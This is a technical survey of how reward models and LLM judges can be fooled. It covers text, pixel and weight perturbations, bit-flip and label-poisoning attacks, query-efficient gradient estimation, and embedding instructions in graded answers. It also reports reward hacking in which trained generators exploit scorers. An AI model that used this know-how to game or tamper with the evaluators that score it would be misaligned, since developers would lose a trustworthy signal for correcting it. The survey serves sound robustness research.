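# Adversarial robustness of reward models and automated evaluators

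## How do automated evaluators rank AI outputs, and what counts as an attack on one?

An automated evaluator is an AI model that scores or compares the outputs of other AI models. Developers use evaluators because human judgement is slow and expensive, and training one chatbot or image generator can require far more judgements than people could supply. An evaluator's adversarial robustness is the extent to which its judgements stay correct when someone is trying to make them wrong.

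Research on the problem began with spam filters and image classifiers. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates attacks on spam filters to 2004. It credits two research groups with finding in 2013 that gradient optimisation could compute small changes to an input that alter a neural network's answer. Evaluators have the same weakness. They are also harder to check than classifiers, whose answers can be compared with known labels, because evaluators estimate quality, which usually has no known correct answer.

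### From an output to a verdict

A reward model is a language model that developers have adapted to give a single number for a prompt and a response. In the usual design, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, a small extra layer converts the model's internal state at the last token (the last word or word fragment) into a score, r. People supply the training data by looking at two responses to the same prompt and picking the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, connects the scores to those choices:

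P(first preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Training adjusts the weights to minimise −log P over the choices people made, which pushes the chosen response's score above the rejected one's.

Suppose two responses score 2.1 and 1.8. The difference is 0.3, exp(−0.3) is about 0.74, and 1/1.74 gives a 57% chance that a person would prefer the first. If an added phrase raises the second response's score by 0.5, to 2.3, the difference becomes −0.2, the first response's chance falls to 45%, and the order reverses. Adding the same constant to both scores would change nothing, because the formula uses only their difference. One such phrase is enough to overcome a gap of 0.3, but overcoming a gap of 3 (a 95% preference) would take more than six, if their effects simply added up. A system that always picks the highest-scoring response makes the same choice whether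 that response leads by 0.2 or by 5.

Some reward models score parts of a response. An outcome reward model estimates, at each token, whether the final answer will be correct, and a process reward model scores each step of the reasoning. Developers commonly combine the step scores by taking the mean or the minimum, and this choice affects what an attacker can do. For example, if a proof consists of one step that scores 0, adding ten harmless steps that score 1 raises the mean to 0.91 but leaves the minimum at 0.

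*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) contrasts discriminative reward models, which have an added scoring layer, with generative ones, which use a language model's ability to write. An LLM judge is a generative model that receives grading instructions and the material to grade, and it can be either general-purpose or fine-tuned. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, define it as a function R = P(X, C), where X is the set of outputs under evaluation, C is the context (instructions, criteria, worked examples) and R is the verdict. The judge gives a single output an absolute grade, chooses between two outputs, and ranks three or more.

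The prompt for MT-Bench, a well-known test of chat models, is an example of C. It contains instructions to write a short explanation, then give a code for answer A, answer B or a tie, and to ignore the order and length of the answers. The judge may not follow these instructions, and Al Masoud and colleagues list bias towards one position among the known faults of LLM judges. Many users also set the sampling temperature to 0, which removes randomness from the verdict. This makes results more repeatable, but it also gives an attacker more consistent verdicts to search against. A more basic weakness is that the answer being evaluated is in the same text as the grading instructions, so it can contain instructions of its own.

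Image scorers vary more in how they are built. Many adapt CLIP or BLIP, two models that relate pictures to text. According to *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), ImageReward adapts BLIP with 137,000 human preference samples, PickScore adapts CLIP with more than 500,000 images and users' choices among them, and HPSv2 adapts CLIP with 798,000 preferences. VQAScore instead uses a question-answering model, and its score is the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether the picture shows what the prompt describes. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) also covers object detectors such as Grounding DINO, which check whether the requested things appear in the picture.

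The newest scorers are much like text reward models. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, describe one from Arena, a company that runs public leaderboards where users vote between two anonymous models. The scorer is a 27-billion-parameter model with a single scoring layer added, trained by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to about 5 million votes on images from more than 100 generators.

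### Where the rankings go

The simplest use is best-of-N sampling, in which a system generates N responses and shows the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the evaluator scores each response a model produces during training, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Benchmarks such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use LLM judges to compare models, and some developers also use them to generate preference labels for training other models. Evaluators can also help developers choose among several models. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on High-dimensional Offline Bandits* (Hosseini, Najafi and Soleymani Baghshah, 2026) studies a version of this in which a bandit algorithm, a method for finding the best option with few trials, works from logged data.

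An evaluator's mistake in best-of-N sampling spoils one answer, but the same mistake repeated throughout training changes how the model behaves for every user.

### What an attacker changes, sees and spends

NIST sorts attacks by the stage at which they occur. During training, an attacker may control some of the data, the labels, the model's parameters or the code. After deployment, the attacker alters the inputs. In Al Masoud and colleagues' formula, an attacker can target the outputs (X), the instructions (C) or P itself, either by editing its weights or by corrupting what it learns from.

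| What the attacker changes | Access needed | Usual unit of attack cost |
|---|---|---|
| Text of a response | Ability to submit responses | Words or characters edited; queries |
| Pixels of an image | Ability to submit images | Size of the pixel change; queries |
| A judge's instructions or criteria | Write access to the grading prompt | Edits to the wording |
| The evaluator's weights | Write access to the file that users load | Size of the change to the weights |
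| Training labels or examples | A place among the annotators or data sources | Number or share of items altered |

The attacker's level of access also matters. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the score. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe results. NIST distinguishes black-box attacks that receive numerical scores from more restricted ones that receive only a final decision, and it reports that recent methods against classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker without the weights can also develop an attack on a substitute model, which may also work on the target.

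The white-box setting is often the ordinary situation for evaluators, although NIST describes it as a very strong assumption, useful mainly for testing the worst case. Hosseini and colleagues point out that developers frequently publish reward models with open weights on platforms such as Hugging Face, so anyone who suspects which one a benchmark uses can download it and practise attacking it.

An attack on an image is usually measured by the size of the change it makes. If δ is the change to a vector of d numbers, its L0 size is the count of numbers altered, its L2 size is the ordinary length √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²), and its L∞ size is the largest single alteration. The same attack can have very different sizes under these measures. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), a study of poisoned image reward models, allows each pixel value to change by at most 8/255, or about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.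 Changing all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image by the full amount would give an L∞ size of about 0.03 and an L2 size of about 12.

The attacker in that study must also get the altered images into the training set, so the attack needs a second unit of measurement, the share of the training set they make up (2% in the main experiments). *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) considers an attacker who can only reverse people's recorded choices, and measures the attack by the fewest reversals needed to steer the reward model to a chosen result. Flipped labels can't be converted into pixel changes or queries, so saying that one attack takes less effort than another means little unless both are measured in the same unit.

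### When a changed verdict is a successful attack

In the earlier example, an added phrase raised the response's score from 1.8 to 2.3. That increase was right if the phrase was a correct worked example, which made the response better, but wrong if it was a stock phrase with no content. Because the score is the same in both cases, distinguishing them requires an independent measure of quality, called the gold score, which may come from human judges, a known correct answer or a stronger model.

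*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) counts an attack on a reward model as successful if it produces a pair of responses where the evaluator scores the first higher but the gold score ranks the second higher. This definition compares only the orderings, so the two scores can be on different scales.

The same researchers noticed a weakness in this test. When two responses are nearly identical, tiny, meaningless differences decide how the evaluator and the gold score each rank them. If each ranking were random, the two would disagree half the time without any skill from the attacker. The researchers therefore added a stricter version for experiments in which a large reward model supplies the gold score. The evaluator must score the attacking response above its average for an ordinary model's responses, while the gold score must be more than 1.96 standard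 deviations below its own average for those responses. They describe this cutoff as the bottom 5%, but for normally distributed scores it would be the bottom 2.5%.

An attack success rate is nearly impossible to interpret without the criterion used to measure it. TextFooler, an older attack that swaps words for synonyms, succeeded on 18.8% of 128 held-out prompts by the looser criterion and on none by the strict one.

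An evaluator can make mistakes before anyone attacks it, so a wrong verdict on an attacked output doesn't prove that the attack worked. Hong and colleagues tested existing scorers on 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with visible defects such as distorted objects. HPS, which scores images by predicted human preference, rated the defective image higher in 94 pairs. Aesthetic Score did so in 118, which is worse than guessing. Someone who presented those pairs as an attack on Aesthetic Score could report a 58% success rate without changing any image. For studies that edit an existing output, the fair measure is how many verdicts were right before the edit and wrong after it.

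A gold score is only as reliable as its source. Bukharin and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard in their controlled experiments. In a separate experiment, they attacked that model and two others, with success rates above 80%. These attacks don't invalidate the controlled results, because the attacker there was optimising against a smaller model rather than the gold one. But a model is "gold" only because an experiment uses it as the reference, and a search aimed at it would find errors too.

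### Random, targeted and class-targeted changes

Evaluators also make mistakes when inputs change by accident, such as through a typo or image compression. Experimenters imitate these accidents with random perturbations, which they draw without regard to how the evaluator responds. Ban and colleagues train their image scorer on such changes, shifting brightness, contrast and saturation and adding random noise to the pixels, so that these surface features affect the score less. In a targeted perturbation, an attacker uses optimisation or search to find a change that moves the verdict in the desired direction. Training on random perturbations does not guarantee robustness to targeted ones, because the attacker can search for changes that the training did not cover.

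Papers on classifiers use "targeted" more narrowly, for an attack that must produce one named label, which is more clearly called a class-targeted attack. If a classifier has 1,000 labels, making it label a cat "toaster" is harder than making it mislabel the cat in any way. When an evaluator compares two answers and can't declare a tie, this distinction disappears because only one wrong verdict is possible. Results on class-targeted attacks therefore don't carry over directly to evaluators.

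### Reward hacking

Evaluators can also be fooled without an attacker. In reward hacking, training a model to score well on an imperfect measure makes it worse at what the measure was meant to capture. Ban and colleagues saw this when they trained an image generator against their own scorer and, separately, against PickScore. The score kept rising while the real quality of the pictures levelled off and then fell. Training rewarded habits such as adding unrequested garbled text and using photographic realism in pictures meant to be cartoons. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports the same pattern with HPSv2, where image quality collapsed into harsh, over-saturated colour at around training step 160 while the score kept climbing.

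*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the gap between proxy scores and human judgement in text, using a fixed gold reward model in place of human judgement and optimising against smaller proxy models. The gold score rose to a maximum and then declined as optimisation continued. This happened with both reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling, so even picking the top-scoring answer from a large enough sample can count as exploiting the evaluator. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the same design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

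Reward hacking and deliberate attacks exploit the same errors in an evaluator. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) names adversarial inputs as one possible source of reward hacking, but notes that an attacker can usually give the evaluator any input, while an agent in training has to produce the input through its own actions. This limits a language model less than a program playing an Atari game, because the language model's actions are text that goes straight to the evaluator. The paper also separates gaming a reward model, which a more accurate model would prevent, from tampering with it, which has to be prevented by protecting the software and the feedback. Attacks on outputs resemble gaming, while attacks on weights and labels resemble tampering, which better accuracy does little to stop.

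The distinction between white-box and black-box also applies to methods for training image generators. Some pass the scorer's gradients directly into the generator, and others use only the scores. Hong and colleagues cite earlier work that hypothesized that this direct use of gradients makes the first group more prone to reward hacking.

In practice, ordinary training and deliberate attacks differ in what they search for. Bukharin and colleagues compared them on one evaluator. They first trained a model to score well, for three times as many steps as gave the best results, and its responses met the strict criterion for a successful attack on 1.3% of the held-out prompts. They then used reinforcement learning to train a model to produce responses that the evaluator scored highly and a second reward model did not. This model succeeded on all of the prompts, although it had the advantage of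 four attempts at each. An evaluator can therefore show few visible failures during ordinary training and still be easy to fool deliberately.

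## How much more does a targeted perturbation achieve than a random one of the same size?

When an evaluator's score is a weighted sum of d numbers, a targeted perturbation of those numbers typically moves the score √d times as far as a random one of the same length. Real evaluators are more complicated, but many behave roughly like this over small changes.

### The linear case

The score is w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, where x is the input and w holds the weight on each coordinate. Adding a change δ to x moves the score by w·δ = ‖w‖ ‖δ‖ cos θ, where ‖w‖ is the L2 length of w and θ is the angle between w and δ. An attacker who can make a change of length e raises the score most by pointing it along w, so that cos θ = 1 and the score rises by e‖w‖.

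When d is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to w. If we choose axes so that w lies along the first one, cos θ is the first coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/d. The typical (root-mean-square) size of cos θ is therefore 1/√d, and a random change typically moves the score by e‖w‖/√d, down as often as up.

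For d = 10,000, the factor is 100. Suppose one output scores 0.3 points lower than another, and a targeted change of length e would raise its score by 0.5. A random change of that length typically moves the score by 0.005. The attacker can close the gap with a targeted change of length 0.6e, while a random change would have to be about 60e long and would still lower the score half the time.

The factor is different under other measures of size. If the limit applies to the largest change in any one coordinate (L∞), the best attack moves every coordinate by the full e in whichever direction raises the score. The score rises by e(|w₁| + … + |w_d|), whereas moving each coordinate by e in a random direction typically changes it by e‖w‖. The ratio is √d if all the weights are equally large, about 0.8√d if they follow a bell curve, and 1 if only one weight is nonzero. For a 224 × 224 colour image,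 √d is 388.

### What repeated tries buy

An attacker who can't see w can still submit many random changes and keep the best. For large d, cos θ follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√d, and the highest of N draws lies about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. The best of N tries therefore achieves about √(2 ln N / d) of the targeted effect. With d = 10,000, that is 0.037 for 1,000 tries and only 0.053 for a million. The approximation runs a little high; the exact average for 1,000 tries is about 0.032.

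An attacker who keeps only the best score discards most of the information in the 1,000 readings. Subtracting the unaltered input's score from each reading gives the value of w·δ for a known direction, and so yields 1,000 linear equations in w. If the readings contain no noise, these equations determine exactly the part of w that lies in the space spanned by those directions. On average, that part has 1,000/d of w's squared length, so with d = 10,000 a change along it achieves √(1,000/10,000) = 0.32 of the targeted effect. This requires only one extra query, for the unaltered input. Reaching 0.32 by keeping the best random try would take more than 10²⁰⁰ tries.

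Using the scores to choose the perturbation matters far more than collecting more scores. When the score is linear, the attacker can fix all the query directions in advance, because only the final perturbation has to depend on the results. When the score is nonlinear, the gradient varies from point to point, so it also helps to choose later queries based on earlier results. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) suggests that attackers could recover a classifier's gradient with fewer queries this way.

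Achieving a fraction f of the targeted effect takes about f²d noiseless queries, so half the effect takes 2,500 queries at d = 10,000 and 250,000 at d = 1,000,000. If each weight stays about as large as d increases, ‖w‖ grows with √d, and a white-box attacker at d = 1,000,000 needs a change only a tenth as long as at d = 10,000. A black-box attacker who wants to stay within a fixed multiple of that length needs 100 times as many queries. An attacker who keeps the length of the change fixed doesn't need more queries, because the gain from m queries, e‖w‖√(m/d), then depends on m and not on d.

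Research on image classifiers showed early on how many queries it can take to estimate a gradient. *A note on hyperparameters in black-box adversarial examples* (2018) explains that measuring the gradient one coordinate at a time, from both sides, takes 2d queries for an input with d coordinates. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) puts this at 536,406 queries for a 299 × 299 colour image, and *Prior Convictions* (2018) describes the number of queries this basic method needs as prohibitive. *AutoZOOM* (2018) averages over random directions instead, which takes fewer queries but gives a rougher estimate. The 2019 paper on sign bits estimates only the sign of each coordinate of the gradient, which is all that an L∞ attack on a linear score requires.

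NIST's figure of under 1,000 queries for recent attacks suggests that a small part of the gradient is often enough. At the dimension of those 299 × 299 images, 1,000 noiseless readings would give about 6% of the white-box effect, still 32 times the typical effect of a random change. Matching the best white-box attack is harder. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) proves a lower bound on the number of queries this takes. The bound depends on the entropy of the classifier's decision boundaries, which is roughly how many different boundaries the attacker has to tell apart.

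All these counts assume the evaluator returns a precise score. An LLM judge that names only a winner gives at most one bit per query, and one that grades on a ten-point scale gives at most 3.3 bits, so an attacker may need many more queries than the linear calculation implies.

### Between random and targeted

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) studies semi-random noise, the smallest change within a random m-dimensional subspace that alters a classifier's answer. Its main result is that this change is about √(d/m) times as long as the smallest change in any direction. Setting m = 1 gives the √d of purely random noise, and m = d gives the full targeted attack. An attacker who controls a random 1% of the dimensions needs a change only ten times as long as the full targeted attack. The 1,000 readings above are the same theorem in another form, with m = 1,000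 and d = 10,000.

For a linear classifier, the proof combines the projection argument already given with bounds on how far a particular random subspace can differ from the average. These bounds are tight when m is at least about 250 but very loose for a single random direction. At 90% confidence, for a boundary between two classes, the required length is between 0.3√d and 33√d, because a random direction can be almost parallel to the boundary.

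The theorem needs an extra condition when the boundary is curved. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by the largest ball that fits against the boundary, on either side, where it bends most sharply. For m = 1 and d = 10,000, the ball's radius must be at least 50,000 times the distance from the input to the boundary, so the boundary must be nearly flat. They couldn't measure this radius in real networks, so they plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundaries, which looked nearly flat except where three classes met.

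The predictions were still accurate. On four image classifiers, with 1,000 random samples each, the measured length averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted length for subspaces with between a hundredth and a quarter of the full dimension. Another subspace, built from copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at different positions and sizes, had only one dimension for every 228 in the image, yet it contained an imperceptible change that altered the classifier's answer.

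Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, asked how often attacks succeed in such subspaces. They ran a standard gradient attack on 10,000 ImageNet pictures, letting it change only a random subset of the pixel values. Success fell substantially only when the attack controlled less than about 10% of them. For a size limit ε in the L_p measure (p > 1), success depended almost entirely on one quantity:

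ε × (m/d)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Under L2 this gives the same square root as before, so an attacker who controls 1% of the values needs a limit ten times as large. Under L∞, q = 1, so the limit must be 100 times as large. L∞ gives each pixel its own allowance, which the attacker loses along with the pixel, while an L2 attacker can use the whole budget on whichever pixels remain.

Godfrey and colleagues count every wrong answer as a success, including answers that were wrong before the attack. Their ImageNet model was about 73% accurate, so its "success rate" is near 27% even with no perturbation. This affects the height of their curves more than how they line up. Both studies used image classifiers and mostly random subspaces. An evaluator that compares two outputs also has a boundary, where the scores tie, so the same geometry should apply if that boundary is similarly flat. An attacker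 who can choose the subspace should do better than either formula predicts.

### Random and chosen bit flips

The same contrast between targeted and random perturbations appears when the attacker changes an evaluator's weights. Computers store each weight as a row of bits, and an attack called Rowhammer can flip some of them by repeatedly accessing neighbouring memory. The number of flips is the natural measure of the attacker's effort.

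Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, compared targeted and random bit flips in ResNet-18, an image classifier whose 8-bit weights total 93 million bits. Their search uses gradients to pick the most promising bit in each layer, tries each flip in turn, keeps the one that does the most harm and repeats. Thirteen targeted flips reduced accuracy from about 70% to 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes, while a hundred random flips lowered accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points.

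The 13 chosen flips did far more damage than the 100 random ones because of where they were, not because they changed the weights more. The number of flips alone doesn't show this, since flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight changes it by 128 steps and flipping the bottom bit changes it by one. But about 12 of every 100 random flips hit a top bit. Measured in steps, the 100 random flips have a typical L2 size of about 520, while 13 chosen flips can't exceed about 460.

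Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, found a similar gap in language models. They flipped only sign bits, which switches a weight between positive and negative. They chose which bits to flip by the weight's magnitude, and in some runs refined the choice with one pass of random input. The table shows accuracy on 50 mathematics problems, with all flips in the first five blocks of each model.

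| Model | Before | After chosen flips | After random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 78% | 0% (2 flips) | 70% (27 flips) |
| Qwen3-4B | 86% | 4% (28 flips) | 80% (100 flips) |
| Nemotron Nano 8B | 94% | 0% (17 flips) | 92% (100 flips) |

The drop from 94% to 92% is one more wrong answer out of 50 problems. The chosen flips are larger perturbations than the random ones, because reversing a large weight changes it more than reversing a small one.

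*Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) reports a much larger random test, which flipped about 15.5 million bits at a time in two 7-billion-parameter models with 8-bit weights. Across 1,000 trials, Llama-2-7B failed once and Qwen2.5-7B failed 34 times. A failure meant that the model's ability to predict text fell far outside the normal range. In the same paper, the 2019 search method broke all eight models it was used on, with between 2 and 18 flips each.

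The √d argument doesn't explain a gap of that size. If an attacker may change one coordinate by a fixed amount, the best choice moves a linear score in proportion to the largest weight in w, while a random choice moves it in proportion to a typical one. The advantage of a chosen flip would disappear if all the weights were equal, and it grows as influence becomes more unevenly spread. In language models, influence is spread very unevenly. Liu and Chen traced some of the rare random failures in a small model, OPT-125M, to single bits, all attached to one internal channel whose signal reached about 6 while neighbouring channels stayed within 0.2. An error in a weight on that channel can have 30 times the immediate effect of the same error on a neighbouring one. When they mixed the channels together to spread the signal out, none of the 1,000 random trials on any of the four models caused a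 failure.

The damage from a targeted bit flip depends on how the bit is chosen. *SBFA* (2025) reports that one well-chosen flip can reduce the accuracy of several language models to nearly zero. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, took the top 64 bits proposed by each of five methods and flipped them one at a time. With a method called AttentionBreaker, 62 of the 64 flips reduced Mistral-7B's accuracy by at least half, but none reduced Gemma-2-2B's by as much as a tenth. With the magnitude method, which Galil and colleagues use without any input data, only one of 192 flips across three models reduced accuracy by a tenth or more.

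Random flips can be just as destructive when the weights are floating-point numbers. Flipping the top bit of a floating-point number's exponent turns 0.15625 into about 5 × 10³⁷. Rakin and colleagues broke the floating-point version of ResNet-18 with one random flip of this kind, and Galil and colleagues cut Qwen3-30B-A3B to 6% with one. In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) estimated that 40–50% of the parameters in typical image classifiers contain a bit that, when flipped, reduces accuracy by more than a tenth. When they simulated Rowhammer attacks with no control over where the flips landed, an average of 15.6 out of 25 runs reduced accuracy that much. In a small classifier with 8-bit weights, no parameter was vulnerable to a single flip.

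Accidental faults follow the same pattern. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026), faults in the top exponent bit silently corrupted the output of GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 about 24% of the time. That was 26 times the rate for faults in low-order bits in GPT-2, and 96 times the rate in Llama 3.2.

These experiments all measure how easily a model breaks. Making an evaluator favour one particular output is harder, because the attacker has to avoid making it produce nonsense, which is easy to notice.

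### Where the linear argument weakens

If the score is curved, a change δ also contributes a second-order term, ½δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. For a random change of length e, this term averages e²/(2d) times the sum of H's diagonal entries, and this average doesn't cancel out over repeated tries. With a gradient w of length 1, e = 1, d = 10,000 and a curvature of −0.1 in every direction, the linear part of a random change typically moves the score up or down by 0.01, but the curvature lowers it by 0.05 every time. Random noise then lowers a rival's score fairly reliably, but it is still a poor way to raise one's own. For larger changes, the gradient at the starting point also becomes unreliable, so the attacker has to keep recomputing it.

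In two dimensions (d = 2), a random change typically has 71% of the effect of a targeted one, and the best of ten random tries averages over 90%. The search can be low-dimensional even when the input has many coordinates, if the attacker can vary only a few settings. For example, someone who can adjust only a picture's brightness, contrast and saturation is searching three dimensions, however many pixels the picture has, and random tries will do nearly as well as gradients.

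In text, the attacker has to pick replacement words from a list instead of moving a small distance along w, so the number of positions and the number of candidates take the place of d. Suppose a response has 20 replaceable words with 50,000 candidates for each, and that the effects on the score add up and follow a bell curve. Choosing the best candidate at every position then raises the score by roughly 20 times the change from a typical random set of replacements. For a single word, the factor is between 4 and 5. Requiring the text to stay readable shortens the list and lowers both factors. This estimate ignores how words affect each other's meaning.

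The √d result assumes that random changes are as likely to lower the score as to raise it, but edits to real outputs often aren't. If a judge scores long answers higher, adding sentences at random raises the score on average, without any search. For n edits with average effect μ and spread σ, the total effect is about nμ, give or take √n σ. Even if μ is only a tenth of σ, the systematic part equals the random part after 100 edits and is twice as large after 400. A random control is still useful, but it has to match the attack in kind as well as size. If the attack adds 50 words to an answer, the control should add 50 words chosen without looking at the score. If the attack also used 1,000 queries, the control should be the best of 1,000 such additions.

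## Do attacks get cheaper as inputs gain dimensions?

As inputs gain dimensions, attacks usually need a smaller change to each coordinate, but the total length of the change often stays about the same or grows. Some apparent disagreements about the effect of dimension come from measuring the size of the change in different ways.

### Three units of cost

The smallest change to x that shifts a linear score w·x by g has Euclidean length g/‖w‖. If the limit is on the L∞ norm instead, the smallest change moves each coordinate by g/(|w₁| + … + |w_d|). The size of a change is also commonly measured by mean squared error, which is the squared length divided by d.

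The effect of d on an attack's difficulty depends on how the weights change as d grows. The table shows the effect of raising d from 10,000 to 1,000,000 when all the weights are about equally large.

| Unit of cost | Each weight keeps its size | Weights shrink as 1/√d | Weights shrink as 1/d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total length (L2) | 10 times smaller | unchanged | 10 times larger |
| Largest change to one coordinate (L∞) | 100 times smaller | 10 times smaller | unchanged |
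| Mean squared error | 10,000 times smaller | 100 times smaller | unchanged |

The last column shows what happens when someone enlarges a picture by copying each pixel and the evaluator averages the copies. The larger picture has more pixels but no more information, and fooling the evaluator takes the same change per pixel as before. Whether attacks on real evaluators get easier as inputs gain dimensions depends on which column those evaluators resemble.

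### Gradients at the start of training

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) proves that ordinary networks are in the middle column before training. Developers initialize each neuron with random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to its number of inputs, which keeps signals from growing or fading between layers. Each weight of a neuron with d inputs is therefore about 1/√d. The squares of the weights add up to about 1 for any d, but the absolute values add up to about √d. The effect of an L∞ attack depends on the sum of the absolute values, so it grows with √d.

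The theorem extends this to deep networks. To first order, an attack within an L_p limit can raise the loss by that limit times the L_q norm of the gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. At the start of training, this norm scales as d^(1/q − 1/2), which is √d for an L∞ attack (q = 1) and constant for an L2 attack (q = 2). The paper concludes that vulnerability grows with √d under every measure because it also lets the attacker's L2 limit grow with √d. That choice makes sense if the concern is how visible the change is at each pixel, but it means that L2 vulnerability grows because the attacker is allowed a larger change, while the network's sensitivity to L2 changes stays constant.

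The proof covers fully connected and convolutional networks with random weights. It doesn't cover residual connections, which let signals skip layers, and its assumptions stop holding once training begins. The researchers therefore also tested trained networks. They enlarged the 32 × 32 photos in CIFAR-10, a standard image set, to as much as 256 × 256 by copying pixels, and trained networks with equal numbers of parameters at each size. The L1 size of the gradient still grew with √d, while accuracy stayed the same. The added vulnerability came from the networks, not the pictures, because a network could have avoided it by averaging the copied pixels.

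As the researchers strengthened adversarial training, vulnerability grew more slowly with d and eventually stopped growing, although accuracy had begun to fall by then. They also tested pictures with real detail by shrinking about 80,000 ImageNet photos from 256 × 256 to smaller sizes, and vulnerability again rose with dimension. Even so, adversarial training on the full-size pictures gave a better balance between accuracy and robustness than training on the shrunken ones, so shrinking images was not the best defence.

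### Why most inputs might lie near an error

The other main argument that attacks get easier as inputs gain dimensions relies on concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, any region that holds a fair share of the points is close to almost all the other points. If real inputs behave this way, no training method can keep a classifier's errors far from typical inputs.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied the artificial task of telling apart points on two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. In 500 dimensions, their network made no mistakes on 20 million random points. A gradient search still found errors on the inner sphere, at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

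"Adversarial Spheres" proves that, for any classifier with accuracy p on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error on that sphere is at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√d, where d is the number of input dimensions. Here Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a bound of 2.33/√500, or about 0.10. Doubling that bound would require cutting the error rate to about 1 in 600,000.

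The √d in this formula appears because the sphere's radius stays at 1, which makes a typical coordinate shrink as d grows. If coordinates keep a typical size of 1, the radius is √d and the total distance is about 2.33 for every d, while the change per coordinate falls as d grows, as in the middle column.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove a similar result for images, treating each one as a point in a cube whose d coordinates run from 0 to 1. The proof has three steps:

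1. It starts in a space where every coordinate follows a bell curve. A known theorem there implies that, for any region holding half the probability, the points within distance t of it hold at least Φ(t).
2. It then maps each coordinate onto the range from 0 to 1. This shrinks every distance by a factor of at least √(2π), or about 2.5, so a change of length ε in the cube reaches at least as far as one of length 2.5ε in the original space.
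3. Finally, it takes a class to which the classifier assigns at most half the cube. The rest of the cube, enlarged by ε, leaves very little volume out of reach, and multiplying this volume by the class's highest density, U, limits the share of the class that can be safe.

The share of the class that the classifier already gets wrong, or would get wrong after some change of length ε, is therefore at least

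1 − U × exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

The theorem as printed has 2π in the exponent, but the proof gives π. If the class is spread evenly over the cube, U = 1. For a change of length 1, exp(−π)/(2π) is about 0.007, so at least 99.3% of the points are open to attack. If that change is spread evenly over 10,000 pixel values, each one changes by 0.01. The formula doesn't contain d, so the required length is the same in every dimension.

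The guarantee is much weaker under L∞. Suppose a classifier uses only one pixel value and splits the cube at 0.5. If every value may change by up to 8/255, an attacker can change the verdict only when that value is within 0.03 of 0.5, which is true in about 6% of the cube for any d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues find that vulnerability grows with d under L∞ because ordinary networks, unlike this classifier, spread their weights over all the inputs.

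Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, prove that small changes can move most inputs from any concentrated distribution into the region where a classifier is wrong. That region may hold only 1% of inputs, but enlarging it a little makes it cover half of them, and enlarging it again makes it cover nearly all. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that an attacker can find such changes in polynomial time when the coordinates are independent. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies related geometry to convolutional networks with random weights.

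The dimension that matters may be the number of random values used to generate a picture, rather than its number of pixels. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a smooth generator turns a random vector of k numbers into each picture. If moving that vector by 1 moves the picture by at most L, a change of length 2L is enough to fool any classifier on more than 80% of pictures, provided no class holds more than half of them. In their scaling, a typical picture has a length of about √k, so with L = 1 the change is a fifth of the picture's length when k = 100 and a fiftieth when k = 10,000. Extra pixels make no difference unless they change k or L.

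### Why real images can escape these results

A class with U = 1 would consist almost entirely of pictures that look like random noise. Neighbouring pixels in real pictures tend to be similar, so real classes occupy a tiny part of the cube. Their density there is enormous, which can make the bound useless.

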